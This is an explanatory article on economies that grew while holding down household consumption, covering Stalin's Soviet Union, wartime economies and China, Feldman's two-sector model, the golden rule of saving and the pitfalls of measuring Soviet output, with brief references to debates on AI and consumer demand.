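# Economies that grew while suppressing household consumption

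## What does it mean for an economy to suppress household consumption?

An economy suppresses household consumption when its policies or institutions hold consumption below what households would choose with the income their work could earn. Household consumption here means what households spend on goods and services for their own use, excluding services the government provides free. Governments have suppressed consumption to industrialise, rearm, fight wars and pay off foreign debt. The best-known cases are the Soviet Union under Stalin, the economies of the Second World War, and China during its decades of investment-led growth. In most of these cases, output grew fast while households got a shrinking share of it.

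The cases bear on the common belief that an economy must eventually stall if it impoverishes ordinary people, because producers depend on their spending. In the 1920s, Henry Ford defended high wages partly by arguing that his own sales depended on them. In a story that O'Toole (2014) relates as legend in *Quote in the News*, Ford's grandson, Henry Ford II, shows the union leader Walter Reuther around an automated factory and asks how Reuther will get the robots to pay union dues. Reuther replies by asking how Ford will get them to buy cars.

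AI has revived the belief. Fortune (2026) reported on a scenario from the research firm Citrini in which AI raises corporate profits, layoffs shrink the American consumer base, and the national accounts show growing "ghost GDP" that never circulates through the real economy. US senator Sanders likewise argued in *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?* that AI companies themselves need customers with enough income to pay them.

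Somebody has to buy what an economy produces, but selling a product also creates income, because the price becomes someone's wages, profit or tax. That is roughly the thought behind the doctrine that supply creates its own demand, which economists associate with Jean-Baptiste Say. The economist Kotlikoff turned to Say in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?* when he asked what happens if nobody can afford what robots make. Neither point establishes who the buyer has to be. In the economies that suppressed consumption, the state, or firms it favoured, did much of the buying, so the record of these economies is evidence on whether ordinary households are necessary customers or only the usual ones.

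### GDP by use

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, minus the value of the inputs used up along the way. Statisticians can count it by asking who bought the final goods. BEA (2025), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives the textbook formula:

GDP = C + I + G + (X − M)

C is household consumption. I is investment, which includes new machinery, buildings and housing, plus changes in stocks of unsold goods. G is government spending on goods and services, from soldiers' pay to school supplies. X is exports and M is imports. Imports are subtracted because the other terms already include foreign-made goods; retail sales data, for instance, do not separate a domestically made shirt from an imported one. CORE Econ's *Unit 3 Aggregate demand and the multiplier model* explains that G excludes pensions and unemployment benefits. Households receive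 these as income, and the money counts in C when they spend it.

According to CORE Econ, household consumption averaged 67.9% of GDP in the United States, 53.5% in Germany and 37.0% in China over 2010–2019. Investment accounts for most of the gap between the United States and China, averaging 20.0% of GDP in the United States and 43.1% in China. Government spending on goods and services was nearly the same in both, at 14.9% and 15.9%, so the Chinese state's direct purchases do not explain the gap.

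Since the shares add up to 100%, household consumption can lose share only if some other use gains it. This is true by accounting and doesn't guarantee that total output will hold up. If households cut their spending by 10 and nobody else spends more, GDP falls by 10, and probably by more as shops lay people off. Reuther's joke is about this outcome. But if the government spends 10 more on tanks, or firms spend 10 more on machine tools, GDP stays the same and factories make different things.

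### Level, share and welfare

People arguing about these economies often fail to distinguish between consumption per person, the consumption share (household consumption as a percentage of GDP), and how well people live.

Suppose output rises from 100 to 200 while the consumption share falls from 80% to 50%. Household consumption rises by a quarter, from 80 to 100, even though its share of output falls. Everything else (investment, government, net exports) rises fivefold, from 20 to 100. Because output doubles, the consumption share could fall as low as 40% before total consumption dropped below its starting level. If the population also grows by a quarter, consumption per person doesn't change.

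Whether households in this example lost anything depends on what output would have been without the suppression. If output would have reached 200 anyway, households consuming 80% of it would have had 160, so they lost 60. But if the extra investment is what doubled output, a country that kept consuming 80% might have ended with output of 120 and consumption of 96, slightly less than the 100 households actually consumed. Much of the argument over whether suppression "worked" is about how much these countries would have produced without it.

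Soviet household consumption per head was about the same in 1940 as in 1913. The economic historian Mark Harrison reports in *Foundations of the Soviet Command Economy, 1917 to 1941* (2016) that output per head was 50% higher in 1940 than in 1913, while household consumption had fallen from four-fifths of national expenditure to barely more than half. With that much growth in output, consumption's share could fall from 80% to about 53% before consumption per head declined. In later decades consumption rose significantly, according to the encyclopedia entry *Economic Growth, Soviet*, even though its share of national product stayed below that of most non-socialist countries.

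Household consumption in China today is a low share of GDP, but its level is rising. Zhou and Jiang (2026) reported in *Global entities hail nation's consumption-led growth* that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) put private consumption at 40.1% of GDP in 2025, against a median well above 50% among the mostly rich members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Yet consumption per person grew by 5.3% in the year to the first half of 2025, with some help from government stimulus, according to AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report on China 2025* (2026). People who call Chinese consumption "weak" usually mean that its share of GDP is low or that it is growing more slowly than they would like, and rarely that Chinese households buy less than they used to.

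Neither number fully measures welfare. INSEE's *Household final consumption expenditure* explains that the French statistical office's measure of household spending excludes the part of a medical or school bill that the state covers. OECD's *Overview of all consumption items* describes both this kind of measure and "actual final consumption", which adds such services back in. A country with free clinics will therefore show lower household consumption than one where patients pay, even if people are equally healthy in both. By 1940 Soviet life expectancy at birth had passed 40 years, against about 30 for a Russian born in 1897, and Harrison connects the better conditions with public health and education campaigns. But those figures are averages, and they describe survivors. The Soviet Union also went through a famine in 1932–34 and forced prisoners to work in camps, sometimes to death. GDP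 misses much else, including whether the goods produced were useful.

### How governments hold consumption down

One method is to keep household income low. If employers pay workers little, or a state buyer pays farmers little for their grain, households have less to spend, even if the shops are fully stocked. Wages are the largest flow of income in most economies, so even modest restraint frees a lot of resources. In Britain in 2024, employees' pay made up 57.9% of net domestic income, according to CORE Econ. In the 1920s, the Communist Party was already constantly pressing Soviet factory managers to get more work out of people while restraining wages, because the government wanted industry's profits for new factories and equipment. McMahon and Polk (2025) argue in *China's Economic Transition* that China's system diverts wealth from households to companies, which put it into factories,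 research and infrastructure.

Another method leaves people their pay but stops them from spending it. In the First World War, as Harrison describes, governments fixed prices below the level at which supply would meet demand, then rationed goods by political priority. The result is forced saving, which is income people keep because law, rationing or empty shops prevent them from spending it. Suppose a munitions worker earns 100 a month but can spend only 70 on rent, rations and whatever else is in the shops. She saves the other 30, and the labour and materials that would have made 30 worth of stockings and furniture go to the war. She may spend her savings when the shops fill up again, or she may decide that overtime is pointless when the extra pay buys nothing. Russian peasants similarly planted less in 1918 because they were forced to sell their food cheaply and could legally buy little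 in return.

The state can also tax income away or borrow it. The Soviet turnover tax was a sales tax equal to the gap between the price the state paid producers and the price it charged buyers. It reduced what wages could buy without changing their nominal amount. Financial repression takes income from savers through rules that hold down interest rates on household savings so that the state or firms can borrow cheaply. Printing money also acts as a tax, because the resulting inflation reduces the value of the money people hold. When the tsar's government covered part of its war deficit this way, inflation reached 6% a month in 1916 and early 1917, and everyone who held roubles helped pay for the army as their money lost value.

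A short piece of arithmetic shows where these methods leave their mark:

consumption share = (household income after tax ÷ GDP) × (1 − household saving rate)

Household consumption as a share of GDP equals the share of GDP that households receive multiplied by the share of that income they spend. Low wages and income taxes reduce the first share, while rationing reduces the second by raising the saving rate. If households receive 60% of GDP and save 35% of that income, consumption is 39% of GDP. The effect of sales taxes is harder to spot because the prices households pay include the tax, which inflates the recorded value of their consumption.

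### Suppression and thrift

If households receive 78% of GDP and choose to save half of it, their consumption is only 39% of GDP, but that would not be suppression. A low consumption share is a reason to look for suppression, not proof of it. To tell whether consumption is suppressed, one has to ask what households would do under different rules.

China is the hard case because no law makes families save, but policy has done a lot to bring about their choice to save for expenses such as hospital bills. The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026) estimates that total saving by households, firms and government was 42.1% of GDP in 2025. McMahon and Polk trace part of the household saving habit to pensions and healthcare that the state has long underfunded, and part to demography, since adults without siblings expect to bear the cost of ageing parents alone. The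 IMF estimates that higher social spending, together with changes to the *hukou* household registration system giving migrants full rights in cities, could raise consumption by up to 3% of GDP in the medium term. That would take consumption's share of GDP from about 40% to about 43%, still well below the OECD median. Either thin welfare provision explains only a modest part of the gap, or undoing its effect would take much larger reforms. Whatever welfare provision does not explain must come from low household income or from thrift that would survive any reform, and economists disagree on the proportions.

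### Who decides what gets made

An economy in which households consume a small share of GDP can still have a fair amount of consumer sovereignty, meaning that buyers' choices decide what is produced. Producers earn more and expand when people buy more of their goods, and they cut back or close when nobody wants what they make. In China, for example, household consumption is only about 40% of GDP, but a phone maker that misjudges households' tastes still loses money.

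Even in the comparatively relaxed 1920s, Soviet industrial managers had no reason to fear buyers, Harrison writes, because heavy public investment kept demand above supply and anything they made would sell. Regulation kept competitors out, subsidies covered losses, and the pressure on managers came from the party.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) bases its warning about AI on the premise that human spending steers production today. It distinguishes a future in which people stay rich but lose relative influence from one in which they cannot meet basic needs. This is close to the difference between a fall in household consumption's share of the economy and a fall in its level.

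### The cases

When household consumption falls as a share of national income, whether its level must also fall depends largely on how much idle capacity the economy has at the start. The United States and Japan both spent close to half of their national income on the military in 1943, according to Times Higher Education's *Costly cogs of war* (1998). Harrison (1988) found in *Resource mobilization for World War II* that American household consumption still kept rising, because many more people were at work and producing more. Japan had no such spare capacity. It kept fighting only by drastically diverting resources from civilians and cutting living standards, according to Danny Reviews' summary of a later collection on the war economies.

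Temin's *Soviet and Nazi economic planning* compares the bureaucracy, fixed prices and incentives of Germany's Four Year Plans and the Soviet Five Year Plans. But the two countries rearmed in the 1930s from very different starting points. Germany began with mass unemployment, and between 1932 and 1938 its output grew by almost three times as much as its military spending, according to figures Harrison cites. The Soviet economy was already overstretched by the late 1930s, so faster rearmament had to take resources from civilian use, mainly household consumption.

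| Case | Dates | Who directed production | Main goal | Household consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1928–1940 | Party leaders, through state plans | Heavy industry and military power | Share fell steeply; level disputed |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1939 | The state, mostly through private firms | Rearmament | Share fell; level disputed |
| United States at war | 1941–1945 | Private firms on government contracts | Victory | Share fell; level rose |
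| Britain at war | 1939–1945 | Government controls over mostly private firms | Victory | Share and level fell |
| Soviet Union at war | 1941–1945 | The state | Survival, then victory | Share and level fell |
| Japan at war | 1937–1945 | Government controls over private firms | Conquest | Share and level fell |
| South Korea and Taiwan | 1960s–1980s | Private and state firms, with government steering credit | Exports and industry | Share fell; level rose |
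| China | 1990s onward | Private and state firms, with government steering credit | Growth, industry and economic security | Share fell, then stayed low; level rose |
| Romania | 1980s | The state | Repaying foreign debt | Level fell |
| North Korea | 1990s | The state | Military strength and the regime's survival | Level collapsed |

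## Can an economy keep growing by making mainly machines?

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, an economist in the Russian Empire, argued in the 1890s that an economy could keep growing by making mainly machines. Many socialists of the time expected capitalism to stall for lack of customers. Tugan-Baranovsky replied that when a machine replaces a worker, demand for bread and shirts falls, but demand for the machine, its fuel and its lubricating oil rises. In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), the Marxist theorist Rosa Luxemburg quotes his conclusion that a society's consumption could shrink while its total demand for goods grew.

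Tugan-Baranovsky thought an economy could keep growing by making mainly machines, provided its industries expanded in the right proportions. If foundries grow, mines must supply more ore and engineering works must take more iron. He blamed economic crises on failures of proportion. Well-informed planners who could move labour and capital freely would, he thought, avoid such crises however little people consumed. He imagined an economy with a single worker left, tending a huge system of machines. If the owners chose to consume little, coal and iron would go into producing more coal and iron until the minerals ran out.

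The Bolshevik theorist Nikolai Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, called the idea of growing by making mainly machines a mad utopia. His main objection was that people build machines, ultimately, to make things for people to use. A larger foundry supplies more machines to the textile mills, which turn out more cloth, and somebody has to buy the cloth. If coal and iron were used only to produce more coal and iron, Bukharin wrote, the last worker might as well spit at the ceiling all day. Karl Kautsky, another Marxist whom Luxemburg quotes, pointed out that hundreds of firms contribute to a single shirt, including those that make the rails and steam engines that carry the cotton. Heavy industry's growing share of output therefore doesn't show that it has stopped depending on demand for consumer goods.

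Bukharin's argument shows that the coal-and-iron economy would be pointless for its people, but not that it would break down. With private firms, that pointlessness could lead to a breakdown, since a steelmaker who sees no future buyers will stop ordering furnaces. *Tugan-Baranowsky and Effective Demand* (2007) describes a Keynesian reading of the theory in which investment can always make up for missing consumer demand, but only if investment keeps rising. A state that wants steel can keep placing the orders itself.

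### Feldman's two sectors

In 1928 Grigorii Feldman, an engineer at Gosplan, the Soviet state planning commission, built a mathematical model of an economy that grows by making mainly machines. He wrote in *National Income and Its Growth* (Feldman, 1928) that he wanted to find out how fast the consumption of the masses could grow. He considered production for its own sake conceivable under socialism only if it was temporary and led to faster growth of consumption later. According to *Fel'dman, Grigorii Alexandrovich* (Ellman, 2018), economists nevertheless regard him as the father of the "heavy industry first" strategy, and the Stalinists cut his work short.

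Feldman started from Karl Marx's division of the economy into producer goods, such as machines and steel, which are used to make other goods, and consumer goods, which households use up. But he divided it differently. One of his sectors contains everything needed to keep consumption at its present level, including cotton and spare parts, and the other contains everything that adds to the country's capacity. Without the second sector, the first could continue indefinitely but could not grow.

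Soviet and Western economists had forgotten the model when Evsey Domar, an American economist who grew up in Russian-speaking Manchuria, restated it in 1957. The Indian planner P. C. Mahalanobis had independently published a similar model in 1953.

In both Feldman's and Domar's versions, capital cannot move between the sectors once it is in place. As Feldman put it, nobody can build a rolling mill with a weaving loom, or weave cloth in a rolling mill. So if households bought less cloth this year, the looms would stand idle and the country would have no more lathes than before. The capacity of the existing machine-making sector determines the amount of investment. Planners decide only where the new machines go, and they hold consumption down by not building textile mills.

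Planners send a share α of new machines back to the machine-making sector and the rest, 1 − α, to the consumer-goods sector. In the worked example below, each unit of capital yields 0.25 units of output a year in the machine sector and 0.33 in the consumer sector. These values come from a set of course notes, *Simple Equations of the Fel'dman Model* (2019), though here a new machine starts work the year after it is made. Capital does not wear out, and the machine sector starts with 100 units of it and the consumer sector with 300.

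machine-sector capital next year = machine-sector capital × (1 + 0.25α)

consumer-sector capital next year = consumer-sector capital + (1 − α) × 0.25 × machine-sector capital

household consumption = 0.33 × consumer-sector capital

In year 0 the economy makes 25 machines and 99 units of consumer goods. With α = 0.2, planners send 5 machines back to the machine sector and 20 to consumer industries, so consumption rises to 105.6 the next year. With α = 0.8, they send 20 to the machine sector and 5 to consumer industries, and consumption rises only to about 100.7, but the machine sector grows by 20% a year instead of 5%.

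| Year | Consumption, α = 0.2 | Consumption, α = 0.8 | Consumption, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| 5 | 135 | 111 | 99 |
| 10 | 182 | 142 | 99 |
| 15 | 241 | 218 | 99 |
| 17 | 270 | 274 | 99 |
| 20 | 317 | 407 | 99 |
| 25 | 414 | 878 | 99 |

Households consume less under the high-investment plan for the first sixteen years, slightly more in year 17, and more than twice as much by year 25. Their total consumption since the start doesn't catch up until year 22, so someone who was fifty at the start might well not live to benefit.

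In year 25, at constant prices, consumption is 83% of output when α = 0.2 and only 27% when α = 0.8, but households consume much more in the second economy.

With α = 1, machine output grows by 25% a year and consumption stays at 99 forever. This is Tugan-Baranovsky's coal-and-iron economy, and its equations are consistent. If machines wore out at 5% a year and planners still sent no new ones to consumer industries, consumption would halve in about fourteen years while machine output kept growing by nearly 20% a year.

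Planners could change course later. If they kept α at 1 for fifteen years and then sent every new machine to consumer industries, consumption would jump from 99 to about 333 in a single year, well above the 255 that households would have had by then under α = 0.2. But planners can argue equally well every year that one more year of machine-building would make the eventual jump larger. The model doesn't guarantee that households will ever get the promised consumption, which depends on whoever chooses α.

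Feldman applied his method to the Soviet Union's First Five-Year Plan in *The Analytical Method of Constructing Perspective Plans* (Feldman, 1929). He calculated from the plan's figures that investment would rise from 23.8% of consumption in 1928 to 72.0% four years later. Consumption's share of national income would then fall from about 81% to about 58%. He still expected consumption to grow many times faster than it ever had in any country.

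### What the model leaves out

Feldman assumed that labour was "available in any quantity and composition". In the worked example, total capital grows from 400 to about 3,050 by year 17 under α = 0.8. If each machine needs as many workers as before, the country needs more than seven times its original workforce just to reach the point where the strategy becomes worthwhile, and thirty times by year 25. Under α = 0.2, the workforce would have to grow about fourfold by year 25. That is also a large increase, but a country with crowded farms might supply much of it.

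The Soviet Union did have crowded farms. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, Allen compared farming in European Russia with farming in parts of North America with a similar climate. Wheat yields per hectare were about the same, but the average North American farm in the 1920s was eight times as large. Mechanisation explains part of the difference, but Allen concludes that even with traditional methods, the Soviet countryside had more people than its farms needed. Factories could hire some of these people without grain output falling much.

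But even where workers are plentiful, somebody has to feed, clothe and house them, which is why Domar later called the absence of labour the model's one basic defect. He also noted that Feldman left out how living standards affect people's ability and willingness to work. If hungry workers produce less, holding consumption at 99 for ever will eventually cut the output of machines too.

The model also describes a closed economy. A country that can sell grain or cloth abroad and buy rolling mills with the proceeds isn't limited by the size of its own machine industry. Grain that its people don't eat can pay for machinery right away. Trade was a poor option for the Soviet Union in the 1930s because world wheat prices had collapsed. Allen argues that the country could build up its own machine industry without relying on wheat exports.

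The result also depends on fixed coefficients, meaning that the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. Feldman's own 1929 calculations gave him reason to doubt this. They showed output per unit of capital in Soviet industry falling over the Five-Year Plan, mainly because fixed capital was to grow so fast. He also thought there were cheaper ways to grow than building heavy industry. His 1928 article prioritized using existing factories more intensively, for instance by running several shifts a day, over enlarging the machine sector.

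Even so, a moderate version of the strategy may have worked for a while. *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (Allen, 2001) reports simulations of the 1930s in which raising the share of producer goods reinvested in the producer-goods sector from 7% to 23% left consumption per head higher by 1940.

### Diminishing returns and the golden rule

Once everyone who can work has a job, additional machines have to share the same workers. A second lathe helps a machinist less than the first did, and a fifth may hardly help at all. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. The standard way to model it, which Robert Solow published in 1956, is to let output depend on capital and labour together:

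output = capital^(1/3) × labour^(2/3)

The exponent of one third, which is capital's share, means that 1% more capital raises output by about a third of 1%. Doubling the number of machines with the same workforce raises output by 26%, whereas in Feldman's model output would double.

Machines also wear out. If a fixed fraction of them fails each year, the cost of replacing them rises in step with the number of machines, while output rises more slowly. Eventually replacement uses up everything the economy saves, and the capital stock stops growing. A higher saving rate lets the stock grow larger before it stops. This speeds up growth, perhaps for decades, but not permanently.

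If capital's share of income is one third, long-run output is proportional to the square root of the saving rate, *s*. Consumption is whatever the economy doesn't save, so it is proportional to (1 − *s*) × √*s*, which is largest when *s* is one third. More generally, long-run consumption is highest when the saving rate equals capital's share, a result economists call the golden rule. The table sets output and consumption at that saving rate to 100.

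| Saving rate | Long-run output | Long-run consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 77 | 93 |
| 33% | 100 | 100 |
| 50% | 122 | 92 |
| 70% | 145 | 65 |

A country that raises its saving rate from 20% to 33% consumes less at first but eventually consumes more than it did before. Feldman had this trade-off in mind. A country that goes on from 33% to 50% ends up with 22% more output but 8% less consumption. Its people are still consuming less generations later, because replacing worn-out machines in the larger stock takes more than all the extra output.

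Consumption in this calculation means everything left after investment, whether or not it reaches households. A ruler who wanted to spend it on tanks and palaces would also do best, in the long run, by saving a third of output. Saving half makes sense for someone who values machines or the output figure for their own sake, or who plans to switch the factories to arms production later and run down the capital stock.

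The ceiling depends on labour being scarce and hard to replace. If capital's share were one half, the best saving rate would also be one half. If machines could do all the work, including making and running more machines, capital's share would be 1 and returns to capital wouldn't diminish. Feldman's arithmetic and Tugan-Baranovsky's story of the single worker would then hold, at least until the coal and iron ran out.

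### Why Soviet growth slowed

The Soviet Union tested the strategy for longest, keeping its investment rate rising for half a century. After the Second World War, its capital stock grew several times faster than its workforce. The table gives average annual growth rates in per cent, which Allen takes from the economist Gur Ofer's estimates. Productivity here is total factor productivity, the part of output growth not explained by increases in labour, capital and, in these estimates, farmland.

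| Period | Output | Capital | Labour | Productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1928–40 | 5.8 | 9.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1950–60 | 5.7 | 9.5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1960–70 | 5.2 | 8.0 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1970–75 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1975–80 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 |
| 1980–85 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

By the early 1980s, capital was still growing by more than 6% a year, but output by only 2%. In 1970 the American economist Martin Weitzman had proposed an explanation based on how easily Soviet producers could replace workers with machines. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. It equals 1 in the Solow calculation above, and researchers often find the same value for rich countries. At 0, every machine needs a fixed crew and adds nothing without one. Weitzman estimated the Soviet figure at 0.4, using data from the 1950s and 1960s.

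In an economy with a capital share of one third and a workforce that has stopped growing, each doubling of capital adds 26% to output if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. If the elasticity is 0.4, the first doubling adds 18%, the second adds 7%, and no amount of capital can raise output by more than 31%. An economy with the lower elasticity can grow quickly while it has idle workers to operate new machines, then stall when they run out, even if investment continues at full pace.

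Allen put Weitzman's estimate into a simple Solow model and found that the model closely tracked Soviet output per head through both fast growth and stagnation. Other records also show the labour shortage. The share of first-shift factory jobs that were vacant rose from 1% in 1960 to 4.9% in 1970 and 12.2% in 1985. During the 1970s, a research director at Gosplan reported that at least a tenth of new capital was unused because there weren't enough workers.

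Easterly and Fischer's *The Soviet Economic Decline* (1995) also found a low elasticity. They noted that capital had outgrown output by just as much in Japan and South Korea, so rapid accumulation alone could not explain the Soviet decline. Beare's *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited* (2008) found an error in their statistical work and showed that correcting it changed the results substantially. In *Reply to Brendan Beare* (2008), Easterly and Fischer accepted the criticism but said that a modified version of their model still pointed to a low elasticity. The estimate is therefore less secure than its long use suggests. The timing of the decline also fits this explanation poorly. Labour grew as fast in the early 1970s as in the 1960s, so a sudden drop in new workers can't have caused the break around 1970. The cause would have to be the accumulated effect of decades in which capital grew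 faster than labour.

The older and more common explanation is technological failure. Soviet managers earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so they avoided switching to new products or processes, which interrupted production. The fall in measured productivity fits this account. But these incentives were decades old by 1970, as Allen points out, and had not prevented respectable productivity growth before then. The fall may also be partly an artefact of the table's productivity figures, which assume an elasticity of 1. If the true elasticity was lower, the same slowdown would show up as diminishing returns.

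Allen himself blames bad investment. Soviet factory designs suggest that engineers could substitute machines for workers quite freely, so in his view the low elasticity reflects what planners did with the machines. From the 1960s they spent heavily on modernising old plants and extracting oil and minerals in Siberia. He compares this to the United States re-equipping the steel and car factories of the Midwest and supplying them from northern Canada, instead of closing them and moving the workers to better jobs. The arms race also drew researchers away from civilian industry. Allen puts its effect at no more than half of the fall in growth per head.

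More recent work fits parts of both explanations. Kukić (2023), in *Technical change and the postwar slowdown in Soviet economic growth*, separated the efficiency of labour from that of capital and found that Soviet labour efficiency kept catching up with the American level for most of the postwar period. Capital efficiency fell because of buildings and other structures. Kukić hypothesises that labour shortages and poor investment policy left the country with a large stock of unfinished and idle structures. An unfinished factory counts as capital in the statistics but produces nothing. A state that starts more factories than it can complete and staff will therefore appear to face steep diminishing returns, even if its machines are good at replacing workers.

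## What does growth measure when the state is the main customer?

The idle Soviet factories counted towards output because statisticians value most things at what the buyer paid. This rule is reasonable in a competitive market. If a loaf sells for 1 and a shirt for 10, and shoppers can buy as many of each as they like, they will keep buying until one more shirt is worth about ten more loaves to them. Competing producers make more of anything that sells for more than it costs to make. Prices therefore tend to reflect both what goods are worth to buyers and what they cost to produce, and so does total output valued at those prices.

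When the state sets the price of a lathe, makes the lathe in one state factory and buys it for another, the price need not reflect what the lathe cost to make or how useful it is to the second factory. If officials doubled the price, the recorded value of the same number of lathes would double too.

The American economist Abram Bergson tried to correct this by valuing Soviet goods at their cost of production. His method, called adjusted factor cost, removes turnover taxes, adds back subsidies, and replaces official profits with a charge for the use of capital. Suppose a coat and a lathe each cost 60 roubles to make, but a turnover tax raises the coat's price to 100 and a subsidy lowers the lathe's to 50. In an economy that makes one of each, consumption is 67% of output at official prices but 50% at factor cost.

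Cost still doesn't measure value, since a factory can put 60 roubles of labour and cloth into a coat that nobody will wear. Bergson answered that the planners, at least, must have wanted what they ordered, so his totals measured output by "planners' preferences". He later put less weight on this idea. Rosefielde (2003), in *Tea Leaves and Productivity*, quotes him conceding in the 1960s that, judged by consumers' preferences, rapid Soviet growth must partly indicate waste, to the extent that the state saved more than consumers would have chosen. Rosefielde also doubts the price correction itself because, in his view, adding a capital charge to a price fixed by officials doesn't show how many coats a country must give up to get another lathe.

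The choice of prices can greatly change the measured share of defence in national income. Harrison (1989), in *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944*, calculated that defence took more than 90% of Soviet national income in 1944 at 1937 prices, but less than 30% at 1944 prices. Mass production had made weapons cheap, while food in the unofficial peasant markets cost 12 to 13 times as much in 1943 as in 1940. At 1937 prices, the defence share for 1943 was 101%, even though civilians were still consuming food. Harrison considered both sets of figures meaningless and used estimates of factor cost instead.

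### One economy, two growth rates

Even accurate prices leave what economists call the index-number problem. Suppose a country industrialises and the price of a machine falls from 10 to 2, while a loaf of bread still costs 1.

| | Early year | Late year | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 10 | 50 | 400% |
| Loaves | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Total output at early prices | 200 | 610 | 205% |
| Total output at late prices | 120 | 210 | 75% |
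| Bread's share at early prices | 50% | 18% | |
| Bread's share at late prices | 83% | 52% | |

Both growth rates are correct. If prices equal costs, making the later output in the early year would have taken 610 units of resources, when the country had only 200. Its capacity to produce a machine-heavy mix of goods has therefore about tripled. But the original, bread-heavy mix would take 120 of the 210 units available in the late year, so the country could now produce only 1.75 times as much of that mix. People who mainly want bread have more reason to care about the lower figure, although they received only 10% more loaves.

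Harrison (2000), in *Soviet Industrial Production, 1928 to 1955*, tabulates Bergson's estimates of Soviet national output. Between 1928 and 1937, output rose by 175% (11.9% a year) at 1928 factor costs, but by 62% (5.5% a year) at 1937 factor costs. The geometric mean of the two, a common compromise, gives about 8.7% a year.

Most of the gap comes from machinery. The American economist Richard Moorsteen found that Soviet output of civilian machinery grew 18-fold over the same years at 1928 prices, ninefold at 1937 prices and between five- and sixfold at 1955 prices. Tractors and motor vehicles rose from 1% of the value of machinery output to 37%, while their prices fell by more than half. Early prices therefore gave the greatest weight to the goods whose output was growing fastest. The choice of base year mattered much less after these shifts. At 1950 factor costs, Bergson's figure for growth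 between 1928 and 1937 is 60%, almost the same as at 1937 costs.

### Hidden inflation

The official Soviet figure for the same period was 286%, well above even Bergson's higher estimate. Soviet statisticians valued output in what they called the unchanged prices of 1926/27, which planners also used to set factories' targets. But by the mid-1930s, relatively few of the goods being produced matched anything made in 1926/27. New products entered the system at the price of their first months of production, when factories made few of them at high cost and general inflation had already raised wages and the price of materials.

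If a tractor cost 5,000 roubles when a factory first made it and 2,000 once it was in mass production, the factory could go on reporting 5,000 roubles of output for each one, and its manager could meet the target with less effort than by making older goods. A coat already on sale in 1926/27, by contrast, kept its old, low price. Harrison argues that the failure to revise the whole price list as costs changed distorted the figures more than the high starting prices did. The official growth rate therefore gave extra weight to the industries the state favoured. In 1937 heavy industry, defence and machine-building made up 50% of Soviet industrial output at the official unchanged prices, but only 35% at the prices factories actually charged.

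Official Soviet figures show industrial output growing 17-fold between 1928 and 1955, after a correction for small workshops missing from the early figures. The Western estimates Harrison prefers show growth of about six- or sevenfold, so the official series overstated the increase by a factor of 2.5 to 3. The overstatement could have arisen without anyone inventing numbers, and most Western specialists doubted that anyone had, though Rosefielde describes Bergson's defence of Soviet data as more of a hunch than a proof. The lowest estimate isn't always the most accurate. Because machinery prices were falling before 1937, Harrison's calculation from Moorsteen's data shows machinery output growing 13-fold, against tenfold in the corrected official series.

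### Bad boots, queues and missing services

Soviet statisticians counted goods as production when they left the factory, so boots that fell apart in a week or rotted in a warehouse still counted. GDP also includes unsold stock, but a private bootmaker with a full warehouse soon has to cut output, while a factory with a guaranteed buyer can overproduce every year. Some Soviet industries also had a single plan price for several grades of a product, so the easiest way to meet the target was to make the lowest grade.

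The accounts leave out time spent queuing. If a shopper waits an hour to buy a loaf for 1 rouble, the statistician records only the rouble. The low price may also understate how much the loaf is worth to shoppers who get one before they run out. Correcting one of these errors without the other could make the estimate worse.

The Soviet concept of national income, net material product, also left out most services that people use directly. It counted goods and the services, such as freight, used to make and deliver them. *Soviet National Accounting for World War II* (Harrison 1993) gives the example of a military clinic, whose drugs, heating and lighting counted while its doctors' wages did not. A country that trained thousands of doctors would show almost no increase in national income until they used more medical supplies. Leaving services out can also raise measured growth when goods output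 grows faster than services. If goods output doubles from 80 to 160 while services rise from 20 to 24, net material product grows by 100%, while a total that includes services grows by 84%.

Officials could also move items between headings. Gosplan's internal wartime figures put defence at 43% of national income in 1942. At the end of the war, its statisticians raised their estimates of national income and reclassified soldiers' food, clothing and other goods as general consumption, which reduced the defence share to 15%.

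### Are weapons output?

Simon Kuznets, who directed the first official American estimates of national income in the 1930s, thought that weapons mostly protected output and shouldn't count as output themselves. A 1937 passage quoted in *The Impolitic Wisdom of Simon Kuznets* describes an ideal measure that would subtract all spending on armaments. The US Commerce Department's wartime head of national accounts, Milton Gilbert, instead counted everything the government bought as final product. *Measures and Motivations* (Kane 2012) traces the dispute to a 1948 exchange in which Kuznets attacked the department's new accounts and Gilbert and his colleagues defended them.

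Kuznets held that production is for people. Flour sold to a bakery doesn't count separately from the bread, because nobody wants flour for its own sake. Similarly, he argued, a tank matters because it protects civilian life. If every government purchase counts in full, government spending raises measured growth by definition, whether or not anyone is better off. He took the same view of some household spending, such as commuting costs, which he called "regrettable necessities".

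Kuznets (1945), in *Treatment of War Output*, calculated American net national product for 1943 under three assumptions about the economy's purpose. If war goods are an end in themselves alongside consumer goods, the total is $167 billion. If they are a kind of investment in protecting future consumption, only additions to the stock of war goods count, after deducting those used up or worn out, and the total falls to about $133 billion. If war is the economy's only purpose, consumer goods count only so far as they add to the number or productivity of workers, and the total is about $80 billion.

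Gilbert's side argued on practical grounds that a government planning a war needs to know how much the economy can produce and who is using it, and that a measure that falls whenever car plants switch to making tanks is little help. They also thought Kuznets's distinction would force statisticians to judge which purchases were truly beneficial. A decade later, George Jaszi, one of Gilbert's colleagues, still denied that "intermediate" government services existed in the sense critics meant. In *The Conceptual Basis of the Accounts* (1958), he compares the idea to the emperor's new clothes.

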